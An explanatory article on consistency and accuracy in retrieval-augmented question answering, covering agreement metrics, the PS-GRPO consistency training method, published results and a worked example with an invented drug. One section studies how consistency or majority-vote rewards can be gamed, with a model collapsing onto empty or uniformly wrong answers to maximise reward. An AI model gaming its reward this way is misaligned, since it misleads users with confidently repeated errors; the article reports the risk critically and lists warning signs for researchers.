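# Consistency and accuracy in retrieval-augmented question answering, and whether consistency alone can be trusted in safety-critical use

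## What consistency and accuracy are, and how each is measured

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions in which a search component, the retriever, first fetches documents that bear on the question, and a language model, the generator, then writes an answer from them. A language model on its own answers from whatever training left in its parameters, and that store is hard to inspect and goes out of date. Fetching documents at the moment of asking lets a hospital or a bank supply its own current texts. González and Díaz (2026), in *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, who work for a vendor of such systems, call this the dominant production design for knowledge-heavy tasks such as enterprise search. In symbols, a question $q$ goes to the retriever $R$, which returns the $k$ best-matching documents $R(q)$,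 and the generator produces the answer

$$y = \mathrm{LLM}(q, R(q)).$$

The question appears twice in that formula, so rewording it can change the answer in two ways. The retriever may fetch different documents, or the generator may produce a different answer from the same ones.

A paraphrase set is a group of different wordings of one question. Information consistency is the degree to which the answers to those wordings have the same core content, even if they are phrased differently. Accuracy is the share of answers that match an independently established correct answer, called a "label" or "gold answer". Measuring accuracy requires someone to know these correct answers. Much of the appeal of consistency is that it is label-free, meaning anyone can compute it from the system's answers alone.

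Take an invented drug, zelphane, with a true limit of 20 mg a day for adults with kidney disease, and five ways of asking about it:

1. What is the maximum daily dose of zelphane for an adult with kidney disease?
2. How much zelphane can an adult with kidney disease take per day at most?
3. For adults with kidney disease, what is the daily limit on zelphane?
4. What is the most zelphane an adult with kidney disease may have in a day?
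5. Zelphane, adult, kidney disease: highest dose per day?

If wording 1 counts as the original question, a system's answers (in mg) can fall out in four ways.

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Share right | Share of pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent, right | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Inconsistent, right on the original | 20 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
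| Inconsistent, wrong on the original | 40 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 30 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Consistent, wrong | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) applies the same four-way division to each example, whereas most evaluations report only averages. A pharmacist who asked twice would have a fair chance of noticing a problem in the two inconsistent rows. Rewording the question would reveal nothing in the last row, where the agreement column matches the first row's.

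The pair count in the table is one way to measure agreement. Zhang and colleagues use an entropy-based score, which also runs from 0 to 1 and reaches 1 when all answers are identical, but takes different values in between. Even simple measures can differ. If four of five answers agree, the most common answer makes up 80% of the total, but only 60% of the pairs match. The same threshold, such as 0.8, can therefore require different levels of agreement depending on the measure.

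### Other things that go by the name of consistency

Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, surveyed work from 2019 to 2025 and found no commonly agreed definition of consistency. Some studies never define the term, and some definitions contradict each other. Three related ideas are easy to confuse with information consistency.

Sampling consistency is agreement among repeated answers to one identical prompt. The answers can differ because language models usually pick each next word with some randomness. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used this agreement to choose an answer. They had a model write out its reasoning on a problem many times (40 in their main experiments), discarded the reasoning, and took the most common final answer. They called the method self-consistency,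 and the name is now also used for sampling agreement in general. Novikova and colleagues warn that a high "temperature", the setting that controls the randomness, can make a model look less consistent than it is, because it forces the model to use words it would normally be unlikely to pick.

"Self-consistency" can also mean the absence of logical contradictions among a model's statements, which is how Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) use it in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*. A model fails their test if it places A to the left of B and B to the left of C, but then places C between A and B. The test doesn't depend on rewording a question. They point out that passing would not be enough, since a model could describe a coherent world in which every country is at the North Pole and covers one square metre.

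Faithfulness is agreement between an answer and the retrieved documents. *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) counts an answer as faithful if its claims follow directly from the retrieved text, and scores correctness separately against a reference answer. If the passage describes Einstein's childhood in Germany, a sentence that places it in Barcelona is unfaithful. González and Díaz measure something similar, which they misleadingly call "answer consistency". They note that an answer can score highly and still be false if the retrieved evidence is false. Suppose the leaflet on zelphane misprints a 20 mg dose as 40 mg. A system that repeats the misprint however the question is worded is faithful and consistent, but its answer would give the patient twice the correct dose.

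Faithfulness scores also depend on how the scorer treats claims that the documents neither support nor contradict. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports scores between 0.893 and 0.902 for all its retrieval methods, and 0.978 for a version of the system with no documents. The scoring tool checked for claims that contradict the documents, and with no documents there was nothing to contradict. A scorer that required support for every claim would have failed the same answers.

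### Splitting consistency between the retriever and the generator

For RAG, the most useful measurement scheme comes from *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025, hereafter "the Con-RAG paper"), by researchers at Capital One and the University of Maryland. The paper mainly presents Con-RAG, a method of training generators to be more consistent. Before any training, it measures consistency at three levels to show where inconsistency comes from.

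Start with a question $q_0$ and its paraphrases $p_1, \dots, p_n$. Retriever consistency ignores the answers and compares the documents. For each pair of paraphrases, count the documents that both fetched and divide by the number of distinct documents that either fetched. This ratio is the Jaccard similarity. With $D_i$ for the set of documents fetched for paraphrase $p_i$, it is

$$J_{ij} = \frac{|D_i \cap D_j|}{|D_i \cup D_j|},$$

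and retriever consistency is the mean of $J_{ij}$ over all $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of paraphrases.

The ratio falls faster than one might expect as the overlap shrinks. If two wordings of a question each retrieve five documents and share four of them, they have 4 documents in common out of 6 distinct ones, which gives 0.67. Sharing three gives 3/7, or 0.43, and sharing two gives 2/8, or 0.25.

Generator consistency isolates the generator's effect by holding the retrieved documents fixed. The generator receives each paraphrase $p_i$ with the documents retrieved for the original question $q_0$, so its answer is $y_i^{\text{fixed}} = \mathrm{LLM}(p_i, R(q_0))$. Any disagreement among these answers comes from the generator's sensitivity to wording.

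End-to-end consistency lets everything vary, as it would for real users. Each paraphrase fetches its own documents, $y_i = \mathrm{LLM}(p_i, R(p_i))$, and the score is the average similarity of the answers over all ordered pairs:

$$C_{\text{e2e}}(q_0) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{sim}(y_i, y_j).$$

Generator consistency is the same average, computed with the fixed-document answers in place of $y_i$. The difference between the two averages shows how much of the disagreement disappears when the same documents are used for every wording of the question.

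### Deciding whether two answers agree

The function $\mathrm{sim}$ still has to be specified. Elazar and colleagues, who first formalised paraphrase consistency in 2021, used exact equality, so a pair scores 1 if the two outputs are the same string and 0 otherwise. This works when the output is a single name but fails for sentences. *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of "I love cats" and "felines are my favorite", which mean nearly the same thing but have no word in common. *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* (2022) kept the pairwise average but replaced equality with a function that detects shared meaning. It tested four such functions, including a paraphrase detector and a model trained to tell whether one sentence entails another.

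The Con-RAG paper reports two versions side by side. One is BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts shared words and word sequences. Let $p_n$ be the share of the candidate's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference text, with repeats counted no more often than the reference contains them. Then

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \log p_n\Big),$$

where the $w_n$ are weights and BP is a brevity penalty. It equals 1 when the candidate is at least as long as the reference and $\exp(1 - r/c)$ when a candidate of $c$ words falls short of a reference of $r$ words.

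Here are three answers to the zelphane question:

- A: "The maximum dose is 20 mg per day."
- B: "Do not exceed 20 mg daily."
- C: "The maximum dose is 40 mg per day."

With single words only ($N = 1$), answer C shares seven of its eight words with A. The two answers are the same length, so there is no brevity penalty and the score is 7/8, or 0.88. Answer B shares two of its six words with A ("20" and "mg"), and the brevity penalty is $\exp(1 - 8/6) = 0.72$, so the score is 0.33 × 0.72, or 0.24. With A as the candidate and B as the reference, the score is 2/8, or 0.25. Because BLEU is not symmetric, the average includes each pair in both orders. In this example, BLEU gives a much higher score to A and C, whose doses differ by a factor of two, than to A and B, which a patient could safely swap.

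The other version asks a larger language model, the judge, whether the two answers in each pair are consistent, yes or no. It should pass A with B and fail A with C. The consistency of a paraphrase set is the share of its pairs that get a yes, which the Con-RAG paper calls information consistency. For long answers, the judge is prompted to look for the same core information. For short answers, it is given only the two sentences, without the question or a definition of "consistent". Two sentences can be compatible without giving the same answer ("the limit is 20 mg" and "the limit depends on kidney function"), and counting such pairs as consistent would raise the score. The paper also used one judge for its experiments with Meta's LLaMA model and another for those with Alibaba's Qwen, so a difference between the two families may be partly due to the judges.

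Measuring accuracy raises the same problem of matching text to text. Exact match accepts only the gold answer. Token F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. Relaxed match accepts any answer that contains the gold answer, so if the gold answer is "20 mg", it accepts "The limit is 20 mg per day" but also "20 mg or 40 mg", which includes a wrong dose. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026), which studies systems that determine when to search, uses relaxed match and reports it separately from the similarity and diversity of answers across wordings. The choice of rule can change the score substantially. The same LLaMA-3.1-8B answers to one set of trivia questions are 56% correct by exact match and 74% by relaxed match.

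### What an ordinary system scores

The Con-RAG paper's baseline is a plain RAG system with LLaMA-3.1-8B as the generator and Wikipedia, cut into short passages, as the corpus. It uses five passages and five paraphrases per question. The generator always output its most probable next word, so random sampling could not cause disagreement between answers. Questions in TriviaQA and HotpotQA have short factual answers, those in 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue require linking several pieces of evidence, and those in ELI5 and Natural Questions require answers of several sentences. All figures are percentages. Accuracy is measured by relaxed match for the first four datasets and by a judge's verdict for the last two.

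| Dataset | Document overlap | Generator consistency (judge) | End-to-end consistency (judge) | End-to-end consistency (BLEU) | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 32.5 | 88.5 | 77.8 | 53.0 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
| HotpotQA | 46.0 | 71.9 | 62.5 | 42.5 | 42.0 | 42.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 52.4 | 76.4 | 65.5 | 38.5 | 37.0 | 32.7 |
| MuSiQue | 36.6 | 69.7 | 48.2 | 27.9 | 12.0 | 11.0 |
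| ELI5 | 27.1 | 74.2 | 62.8 | 8.6 | 74.0 | 71.3 |
| Natural Questions | 38.9 | 68.2 | 53.2 | 14.2 | 61.0 | 58.8 |

The generator is a small open model from 2024, and the paper gives no error bars, so the table illustrates the measures better than it describes current systems.

Average document overlap across paraphrases in the Con-RAG paper runs from 27 to 52%. The paper says paraphrases often retrieve non-overlapping sets, which is a little strong, since these averages correspond to roughly two or three shared documents out of five. Still, overlap is much higher when the same prompt is repeated. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) measured the same kind of overlap across five calls with the same question and an ordinary retriever, and found between 84 and 100%. For 2WikiMultiHopQA the figure was 84%, against 52% across paraphrases in the Con-RAG paper. The two systems were not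 identical, but one would expect a difference in this direction because a sampling-consistency test mostly keeps the same evidence, while a paraphrase test changes it.

Holding the documents fixed raises agreement on every dataset, by 21.5 points on MuSiQue, but never to 100%. On TriviaQA, more than a tenth of the pairs still disagree even when the generator receives identical evidence.

BLEU and the judge give very different scores for long answers. On ELI5, whose questions ask for explanations in plain terms, end-to-end consistency is 8.6% by BLEU and 62.8% by the judge. Long explanations rarely share the same sentences, so a minimum BLEU score for such a system would mostly reject answers for changes in phrasing.

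Accuracy hardly changes when questions are reworded. It goes from 74.0 to 73.3 on TriviaQA and from 42.0 to 42.4 on HotpotQA, and only 2WikiMultiHopQA loses more than three points. Yet 22% of answer pairs on TriviaQA disagree. Average accuracy can stay nearly the same because about as many answers go from wrong to right as from right to wrong, while others change from one wrong answer to another. A user can therefore get a wrong answer because of how they phrased the question, even when average accuracy is stable.

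*The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (Hagström, Saynova and colleagues, 2023) tested Atlas, an early retrieval-augmented model, on some 21,800 facts, each put in several wordings (the painter Anne Redpath "passed away in" a city, her "life ended in" it). The paper reports three scores: accuracy on the original wording, agreement between pairs of wordings, and the share of facts that the model got right on every wording. The smaller version of Atlas scored 0.80 on the first, 0.74 on the second and 0.42 on the third. Roughly half of the facts it got right in the original wording, it got wrong in at least one other. The all-wordings score gets stricter with every wording added, so 0.42 is not comparable across benchmarks, but it is the only one of the three scores that guards against flips hidden in an average.

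### Whether the paraphrases really ask the same thing

A consistency score is valid only if every wording of a question in the set has the same correct answer. If one wording has a different correct answer, a system that answers them all correctly gets a lower consistency score.

None of the datasets in the Con-RAG paper came with paraphrases, so the researchers had a larger model, LLaMA-3.1-70B, write them. Some early paraphrases changed the meaning of the question. For example, "What nationality was Person X?", with the answer "American", became "What was the ethnic background of Person X?" The researchers then showed the paraphrasing model the gold answer and required every new wording to have that answer. The RAG system under test was not given the answer. On HotpotQA, exact-match accuracy was 37.0% on the original questions, 36.4% on paraphrases written with the gold answer in view,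 and 27.4% on paraphrases written without it. The 9-point difference between the two sets of paraphrases was caused by how the test questions were written, not by the system.

This remedy requires knowing the correct answers in advance. A deployed system doesn't have them, so if it rewords questions to check itself, the rewordings will drift in meaning unless something else prevents it. Zhang and colleagues use a second model to validate each variant before the test, and 98.8% of the variants passed, though a validator can catch only the drift it recognises. The Con-RAG paper did not use gold answers when paraphrasing long-form questions and states that the problem does not arise there. That may be true, but drift is harder to catch in an open-ended question because there is no single answer that would change.

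### What agreement implies about accuracy

For questions with exactly one right answer, perfect accuracy implies perfect consistency, because if every answer in a paraphrase set is right, all of them are the same. The reverse is not true, as the last row of the zelphane table shows. Two different answers cannot both be right, so every disagreeing pair contains at least one error, and these pairs can be found without labels.

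Suppose that a set has $n$ wordings and that the system answers $m$ of them correctly, so that its accuracy is $a = m/n$. Let $C$ be the share of pairs that agree. An agreeing pair is either right twice or wrong twice. The pairs that are right twice make up a share $\frac{m(m-1)}{n(n-1)}$ of all pairs, and since $\frac{m-1}{n-1}$ is never more than 1, that share is at most $\frac{m}{n}$, which is $a$. Write $W$ for the share of pairs that agree on a wrong answer. Then

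$$W = C - \frac{m(m-1)}{n(n-1)} \;\geq\; C - a.$$

So at least $C - a$ of all pairs agree on an error. The inequality holds for each question and therefore for averages over many questions, so it can be applied to published tables. The true share can be well above this lower bound. In the third row of the zelphane table, $C$ is 0.1 and $a$ is 0.2, so the bound is negative and uninformative, although one pair in ten agrees on the wrong answer, 40 mg. The exact share is $C - a$ plus half the share of pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong.

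The Con-RAG paper reports both numbers needed for this subtraction but does not do it. If $C$ is the judge's end-to-end consistency and $a$ is relaxed-match accuracy on paraphrases, the share of pairs that agree on a wrong answer is at least 4.5% on TriviaQA, 20.1% on HotpotQA, 32.8% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 37.2% on MuSiQue. Only 48.2% of the MuSiQue pairs agree at all, so more than three-quarters of those that agree do so on a wrong answer.

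These figures call for some caution because $C$ and $a$ are measured differently. A lenient judge inflates $C$, and relaxed match lowers $a$ by missing correct answers that are worded unexpectedly, so both errors enlarge the difference. Refusals could also enlarge it, because if the generator replied to several wordings of a question that the documents did not contain the answer, those replies would agree with each other but match no gold answer. A repeated refusal is much less dangerous than a repeated wrong dose. Still, these effects seem unlikely to explain the whole 37-point difference. The figures also follow a plausible pattern, in which more of the agreement is on errors when the questions are harder.

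A floor on shared errors applies to a whole set of answers, so it can't be used to decide which ones to distrust. For that, studies measure how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, usually by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a score no better than chance and 1 for perfect separation.

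Two long answers can both be accurate without being consistent. Asked what a patient should know before starting zelphane, a system may explain the kidney tests in one answer and warn about alcohol in another. Both can be right, but they don't share the same core content. Perfect accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee any consistency, and a disagreement doesn't prove an error. The floor on shared errors still holds in principle, since it requires only that two agreeing answers be both right or both wrong. Long answers may not meet even that condition, because two explanations can share their main point while one adds a false sentence. The floor is also uninformative on ELI5, where consistency is 62.8% and accuracy on paraphrases is 71.3%, so subtracting accuracy from consistency gives a negative number. The judge's instructions for long answers count two answers as inconsistent if they "address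 the underlying question in different ways", so a system can lose points for giving two patients different but sound advice.

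## The case for consistency as a requirement in its own right

Some researchers and companies hold that people who ask the same question should get the same guidance, and that this matters separately from whether the guidance is right. They would count it as a fault if a system gave two patients different answers to the same question, even if both answers were sound.

The Con-RAG paper starts from a case in which two wordings of a question lead to different answers that are both correct. It treats such variation as acceptable in many uses, but not in health care, finance or law. One of its examples is a bank's assistant that gives different instructions when a customer asks about "closing" a savings account than when a customer asks about "shutting down" one. If only one set of instructions mentions standing payments, both can be accurate, but the customer who receives the other set could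 miss a payment.

Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, make the fullest argument for treating consistency as a requirement in its own right. They argue that new employees should all get the same account of company policy, customers should get the same answer about a warranty however they phrase the question, and financial disclosures and insurance terms should be identical for everyone. A bank whose disclosures change with the customer's phrasing risks breaking disclosure rules. They add that we would doubt a professional who answered the same question differently on different days.

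They go on to call consistency a "legal imperative" and cite four cases, which support the claim to different degrees. In one, a tribunal in British Columbia found liability for a chatbot's misstatement. The statement was wrong, and a chatbot that repeated it to every customer would have invited more claims. *Mobley v. Workday* and *Harper v. Sirius XM*, two suits that allege bias in hiring, support the claim more directly because unequal treatment is itself the alleged harm. The fourth, the wrongful-death claim in *Raine v. OpenAI*, concerns a system that did not always behave safely. The claimants wanted safe behaviour every time, which requires more than agreement between answers.

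Prabhune and colleagues argue that answers should match when the questions are equivalent and the relevant facts about the person are the same. Answers should still differ when those facts differ. A tutoring system should adapt to what a student knows, and medical guidance should change with age, pregnancy or other illnesses. In the zelphane example, a patient without kidney disease may properly get a different limit, but asking for the "most" instead of the "maximum" should not change the answer. Someone still has to decide which facts are relevant. For example, the test Prabhune and colleagues use compares answers given to men and women, a difference that should not affect a job recommendation but may well affect a medical one.

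Treating consistency as a separate goal is also practical, because developers can measure it even when a question has no single correct answer, as is often the case with advice on careers or investments. The Con-RAG paper adds that language models increasingly work as agents, which take a series of actions and use tools such as web search. If an agent gets a different answer at one step because of how it phrased a query, every later step can change too.

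### How PS-GRPO trains for consistency

The baseline system in the previous section showed that neither retrieval nor removing random sampling provides this consistency. The Con-RAG paper therefore trains the generator with Paraphrased Set Group Relative Policy Optimization (PS-GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model produces answers, a formula gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes answers with higher rewards more likely. For each training question, the method works as follows.

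1. A language model writes $n$ paraphrases (six in the main experiments), and the retriever fetches documents for each one separately.
2. The generator samples $g$ answers to each paraphrase (four in the main experiments), with enough randomness for them to differ. That makes 24 answers.
3. Each answer gets a reward equal to its average similarity to the answers given to the other paraphrases.
4. The algorithm takes the answers to one paraphrase, subtracts their mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, is positive for answers that did better than the others to that paraphrase.
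5. The algorithm adjusts the generator so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and it limits how much one update can change.

If $o_{ij}$ is the $j$-th answer to paraphrase $i$, its reward and advantage are

$$r_{ij} = \frac{1}{(n-1)g} \sum_{u \neq i} \sum_{m=1}^{g} \mathrm{sim}(o_{ij}, o_{um}), \qquad \hat{A}_{ij} = \frac{r_{ij} - \mu_i}{\sigma_i},$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for paraphrase $i$.

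Suppose there are three wordings of the zelphane question and two sampled answers to each.

| Wording | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 mg | 40 mg |
| 2 | 20 mg | 20 mg |
| 3 | 20 mg | 40 mg |

Single-word BLEU measures the similarity of short answers. It gives 1 to identical answers and 0.5 to "20 mg" and "40 mg", which share one of their two words. For wording 1, comparing "20 mg" with the four answers to the other wordings gives a reward of (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. Comparing "40 mg" with the same four gives (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1)/4 = 0.625. The two rewards have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.125, so the advantages are +1 and −1, and training makes "20 mg" more likely. If the two doses were swapped throughout the table, the arithmetic would be the same and training would make the wrong dose more likely.

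Where correct answers are known, PS-GRPO can add an accuracy reward, the token F1 score against the gold answer. The paper weights the consistency and accuracy rewards equally. "20 mg" has an F1 of 1 and "40 mg" has 0.5. In the swapped table, the two rewards add up to 0.625 + 1 = 1.625 for the right dose and 0.875 + 0.5 = 1.375 for the wrong one, so training favours the right dose even though most answers to the other wordings are wrong. If all four of those answers were "40 mg", however, both totals would be 1.5, and training would not favour the right dose.

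The last part is an optional penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's word probabilities have moved from the original model's. A coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. The researchers used $\beta = 0$ on the datasets with short answers, where they rewarded both consistency and accuracy. On those with long answers, they rewarded consistency alone and used $\beta = 0.05$.

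BLEU is a crude measure of agreement, but it takes little compute. Comparing each of the 24 answers with all 20 answers to the other paraphrases takes 480 comparisons per question. The researchers reduced this to 72 by comparing each answer with only three others, chosen at random from different paraphrases. They also tried BERTScore, which uses a small language model to compare meaning. On Natural Questions, this raised the judge's consistency score only slightly, from 59.3% to 60.1%, while word overlap between answers fell. The gain in agreement therefore doesn't seem to depend on making the wording identical.

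Prabhune and colleagues also train for consistency with GRPO, but their reward compares only the Shannon entropy of two answers, which measures how varied the symbols in a text are. "The maximum dose is 20 mg per day" and "The maximum dose is 40 mg per day" have the same entropy, so the pair would get the highest possible score for stability. In their test on job recommendations, average entropy was 4.56 for men and 4.62 for women before training, and 4.56 for both afterwards. The original gap was not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.07), and closing it shows little about whether men and women got the same advice.

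### What the training achieved

The table compares the untrained LLaMA-3.1-8B system with the same system after PS-GRPO training. All figures are percentages, and accuracy is measured on the original wordings. The consistency figures come from the judge, as do the accuracy figures for ELI5 and Natural Questions.

| Dataset | Exact match | Relaxed match or judged accuracy | End-to-end consistency | Generator consistency |
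|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 56 → 77 | 74 → 83 | 77.8 → 91.3 | 88.5 → 93.0 |
| HotpotQA | 37 → 45 | 42 → 48 | 62.5 → 73.6 | 71.9 → 88.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 28 → 39 | 37 → 40 | 65.5 → 77.8 | 76.4 → 95.5 |
| MuSiQue | 8 → 23 | 12 → 25 | 48.2 → 72.3 | 69.7 → 92.7 |
| ELI5 (no labels) | – | 74 → 78 | 62.8 → 72.7 | 74.2 → 80.8 |
| Natural Questions (no labels) | – | 61 → 59 | 53.2 → 59.3 | 68.2 → 75.5 |

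Consistency rose on every dataset, and accuracy fell on only one, by two points. For someone who wants consistency for its own sake, this is the main result, because it suggests that a developer can increase consistency without losing much accuracy.

The accuracy gains are harder to interpret. Nearly all the accuracy scores on original questions are whole percentages, as they would be with 100 test questions per dataset. If so, the ELI5 gain is four questions and the Natural Questions loss is two, and either could be chance. The 21-point gain in exact match on TriviaQA is much too large to be chance, but relaxed match rose by only nine points. Much of the exact-match gain may therefore come from answers that already contained the right name and now match the gold answer exactly.

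The same pattern appears in the experiment that isolates the consistency reward. On TriviaQA with Qwen-2.5-3B, the researchers compared three rewards.

| Reward | Exact match | Relaxed match | End-to-end consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 42.0 | 58.0 | 73.0 |
| Consistency only | 51.5 | 59.0 | 79.0 |
| Accuracy only | 54.0 | 60.4 | 75.0 |
| Both | 60.0 | 68.0 | 81.8 |

The Con-RAG paper cites the rise in exact match from 42.0 to 51.5 as evidence that consistency training improves accuracy without labels, but relaxed match rose by only one point. The last row gives the method better support, since adding the consistency reward to the accuracy reward raised relaxed match from 60.4% to 68.0%. Rewarding agreement therefore seems to help when training also uses labels.

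The largest gain without labels was Qwen's on ELI5, where judged accuracy rose from 38% to 58%. Other results in the paper suggest that much of this gain had little to do with consistency. Sampling from the untrained model at a temperature of 0.5, instead of always taking its most probable next word, raised judged accuracy to 52%. The researchers also trained a version with exact match as the similarity measure. Two long answers almost never match word for word, so this reward should have taught the model very little, yet its judged accuracy reached 49%.

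Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on gold answers did badly on TriviaQA, with 24% exact match. On MuSiQue, it reached 22% exact match and 69.3% end-to-end consistency, close to PS-GRPO's 23% and 72.3%. On Natural Questions, the researchers also tried standard GRPO with a reward for BLEU similarity to the gold answer. Its judged accuracy was 52%, against 59% for PS-GRPO. They conclude that agreement across paraphrases is the better training signal, although both systems scored below the untrained one, which reached 61%.

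The researchers offer two hypotheses for the accuracy gains. Training on several wordings together may work like data augmentation, in which an image model trains on cropped and flipped copies of a picture and learns to ignore those changes. Correct answers may also recur across wordings and documents more often than invented ones, so rewarding agreement would favour correct answers. The second hypothesis assumes that agreement is evidence of correctness, which is a separate claim with its own evidence.

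The researchers trained the generator on ELI5 and tested it on Natural Questions, then did the reverse, to check whether it had merely learned safe, generic replies for one dataset. The model trained on Natural Questions had the same accuracy on ELI5 as the untrained system (74%) and higher consistency (69.5% against 62.8%). The model trained on ELI5 was more consistent on Natural Questions than the untrained system (56.8% against 53.2%) but less accurate (57% against 61%). The learned behaviour carries over to new questions, though less strongly.

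On Natural Questions, training helped most where the paraphrases retrieved mostly different documents. End-to-end consistency rose from 41.5 to 55.2% for those questions, but only from 64.9 to 67.5% where at least half the documents overlapped. This is useful to a company that relies on an outside search service and can't change what it returns. But a model could also give the same answer from different documents by relying on them less. The paper reports accuracy and consistency but not faithfulness, which would help detect this.

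### When agreement rises faster than accuracy

The current version of the Con-RAG paper states that "consistency is not correctness" and warns that a consistently wrong system may seem more authoritative. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the datasets, 92.7% of answer pairs agreed after training when the documents were held fixed, but only 25% of answers to the original questions were right by relaxed match.

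The lower bound $C - a$ from the previous section gives the minimum amount of agreement on wrong answers in ordinary use. End-to-end consistency minus accuracy was 48.2 − 12.0 = 36.2 points before training and 72.3 − 25.0 = 47.3 points after. These differences are calculated from the published figures and do not appear in the paper. Both use accuracy on the original wordings. The earlier figure of 37.2 used accuracy on paraphrases, which the paper reports only for the untrained system.

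A higher lower bound does not prove that the true share rose, but the same numbers also give an upper bound. The true share is $C - a$ plus half the share of pairs with one right and one wrong answer. All such pairs disagree, so they make up at most $1 - C$ of the total, and the true share is at most $C - a + (1 - C)/2$. It also can't exceed $C$, the share of pairs that agree.

| Dataset | Pairs that agree on a wrong answer, before training (%) | After training (%) |
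|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 3.8 to 14.9 | 8.3 to 12.7 |
| HotpotQA | 20.5 to 39.3 | 25.6 to 38.8 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 28.5 to 45.8 | 37.8 to 48.9 |
| MuSiQue | 36.2 to 48.2 | 47.3 to 61.2 |

On the first three datasets, the ranges overlap so much that shared errors could have become either more or less common. On MuSiQue, the ranges overlap by less than one point. Shared errors could have failed to increase there only if fewer than 1% of pairs agreed on a right answer before training. If we take the figures at face value, that seems very unlikely, because 12% of answers were right.

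The later range may be too high. Accuracy was measured on the original questions and consistency on the paraphrases, so the range is too high if training improved accuracy more on the paraphrases than on the originals. Repeated refusals may also count as shared errors, in which case a generator that learned to refuse in the same words each time would raise the calculated share without misleading anyone.

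Training also doubled accuracy on MuSiQue, so more people would get a right answer. But those who got a wrong one would be less likely to find out by asking again. The researchers acknowledge that their method can produce consistent errors and argue that these are better than inconsistent ones. Whether that is true depends on how people use the answers.

### Collapse onto an empty or wrong answer

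A generator can earn a high consistency reward without answering anything, for example by replying "Please consult your doctor" to every wording of every question. It could also give the same specific wrong answer to every wording of a question, which would be harder to notice.

Most of the evidence on this risk comes from a related technique, majority-vote reinforcement learning. The model samples several answers to the same prompt and gets a reward for each one that matches the most common answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right.

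Chance can even decide which answer wins. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied questions where two answers start out almost equally likely. In one simulated example, the answer that began in second place won 30% of the time because of chance differences in the first few samples. In the runs they continued, none of the 1,792 questions where one answer had reached a probability of 95% later switched to another answer. A right answer with a narrow lead can therefore lose early, and more training of the same kind is unlikely to bring it back.

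Rahman, Shen and colleagues found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) that majority-vote rewards gave lasting improvement only in models specialised in mathematics. A general-purpose Qwen model trained on science questions improved at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as its outputs converged on a single answer. *From the Inside Out* (2026) followed another Qwen model through training on competition mathematics. The share of samples that gave the most common answer rose much faster than in training with true labels, but accuracy did not improve.

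Label-free training does sometimes work, but when it does is unsettled, according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026). The paper examines whole batches of questions to find an answer. If the errors on different questions are unrelated, their effects on the model can cancel out and leave the useful part of the training signal.

PS-GRPO may be better protected from collapse than majority voting because it compares answers across several wordings, which often come with different documents, and gives partial credit for similar answers. The Con-RAG experiments showed no collapse, even when training on TriviaQA used the consistency reward alone and no KL penalty. But the Qwen model in Rahman and colleagues' experiment also improved before it collapsed, so a successful run of limited length doesn't rule out a later collapse.

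The Con-RAG paper lists several warning signs to watch for during training:

- word overlap between answers rises while consistency according to the judge, or judged accuracy, falls;
- answers get shorter or use a smaller range of word sequences;
- the KL divergence from the original model grows quickly.

Its example is the system fine-tuned on reference answers to Natural Questions. Word overlap rose from 14.2% to 37.1%, while the judge's scores fell from 53.2% to 36.2% for consistency and from 61% to 22% for accuracy. The signs should work well for detecting empty or formulaic answers, but they are less reliable for detecting a specific wrong answer, because word overlap and the judge's consistency score can then rise together and only the accuracy score would fall.

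As safeguards, the researchers recommend using the accuracy reward wherever gold answers exist, and otherwise a small KL penalty, increased if a warning sign appears. They advise developers to choose $\beta$ by judged accuracy on a small set of questions kept out of training, not by the training reward, which keeps rising as the penalty gets weaker. Even label-free training therefore needs some check on whether answers are right. The penalty keeps the generator close to the original model, so it discourages new kinds of bad answers but does not protect against errors the original model already made.

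## The case that agreement is evidence of correctness

Rewarding agreement can improve accuracy without labels only if answers that agree tend to be right. People usually expect this because a question with one right answer has many wrong ones. If two pharmacists calculate a dose separately and make unrelated mistakes, they will probably get different numbers, so if their numbers match, they are probably right.

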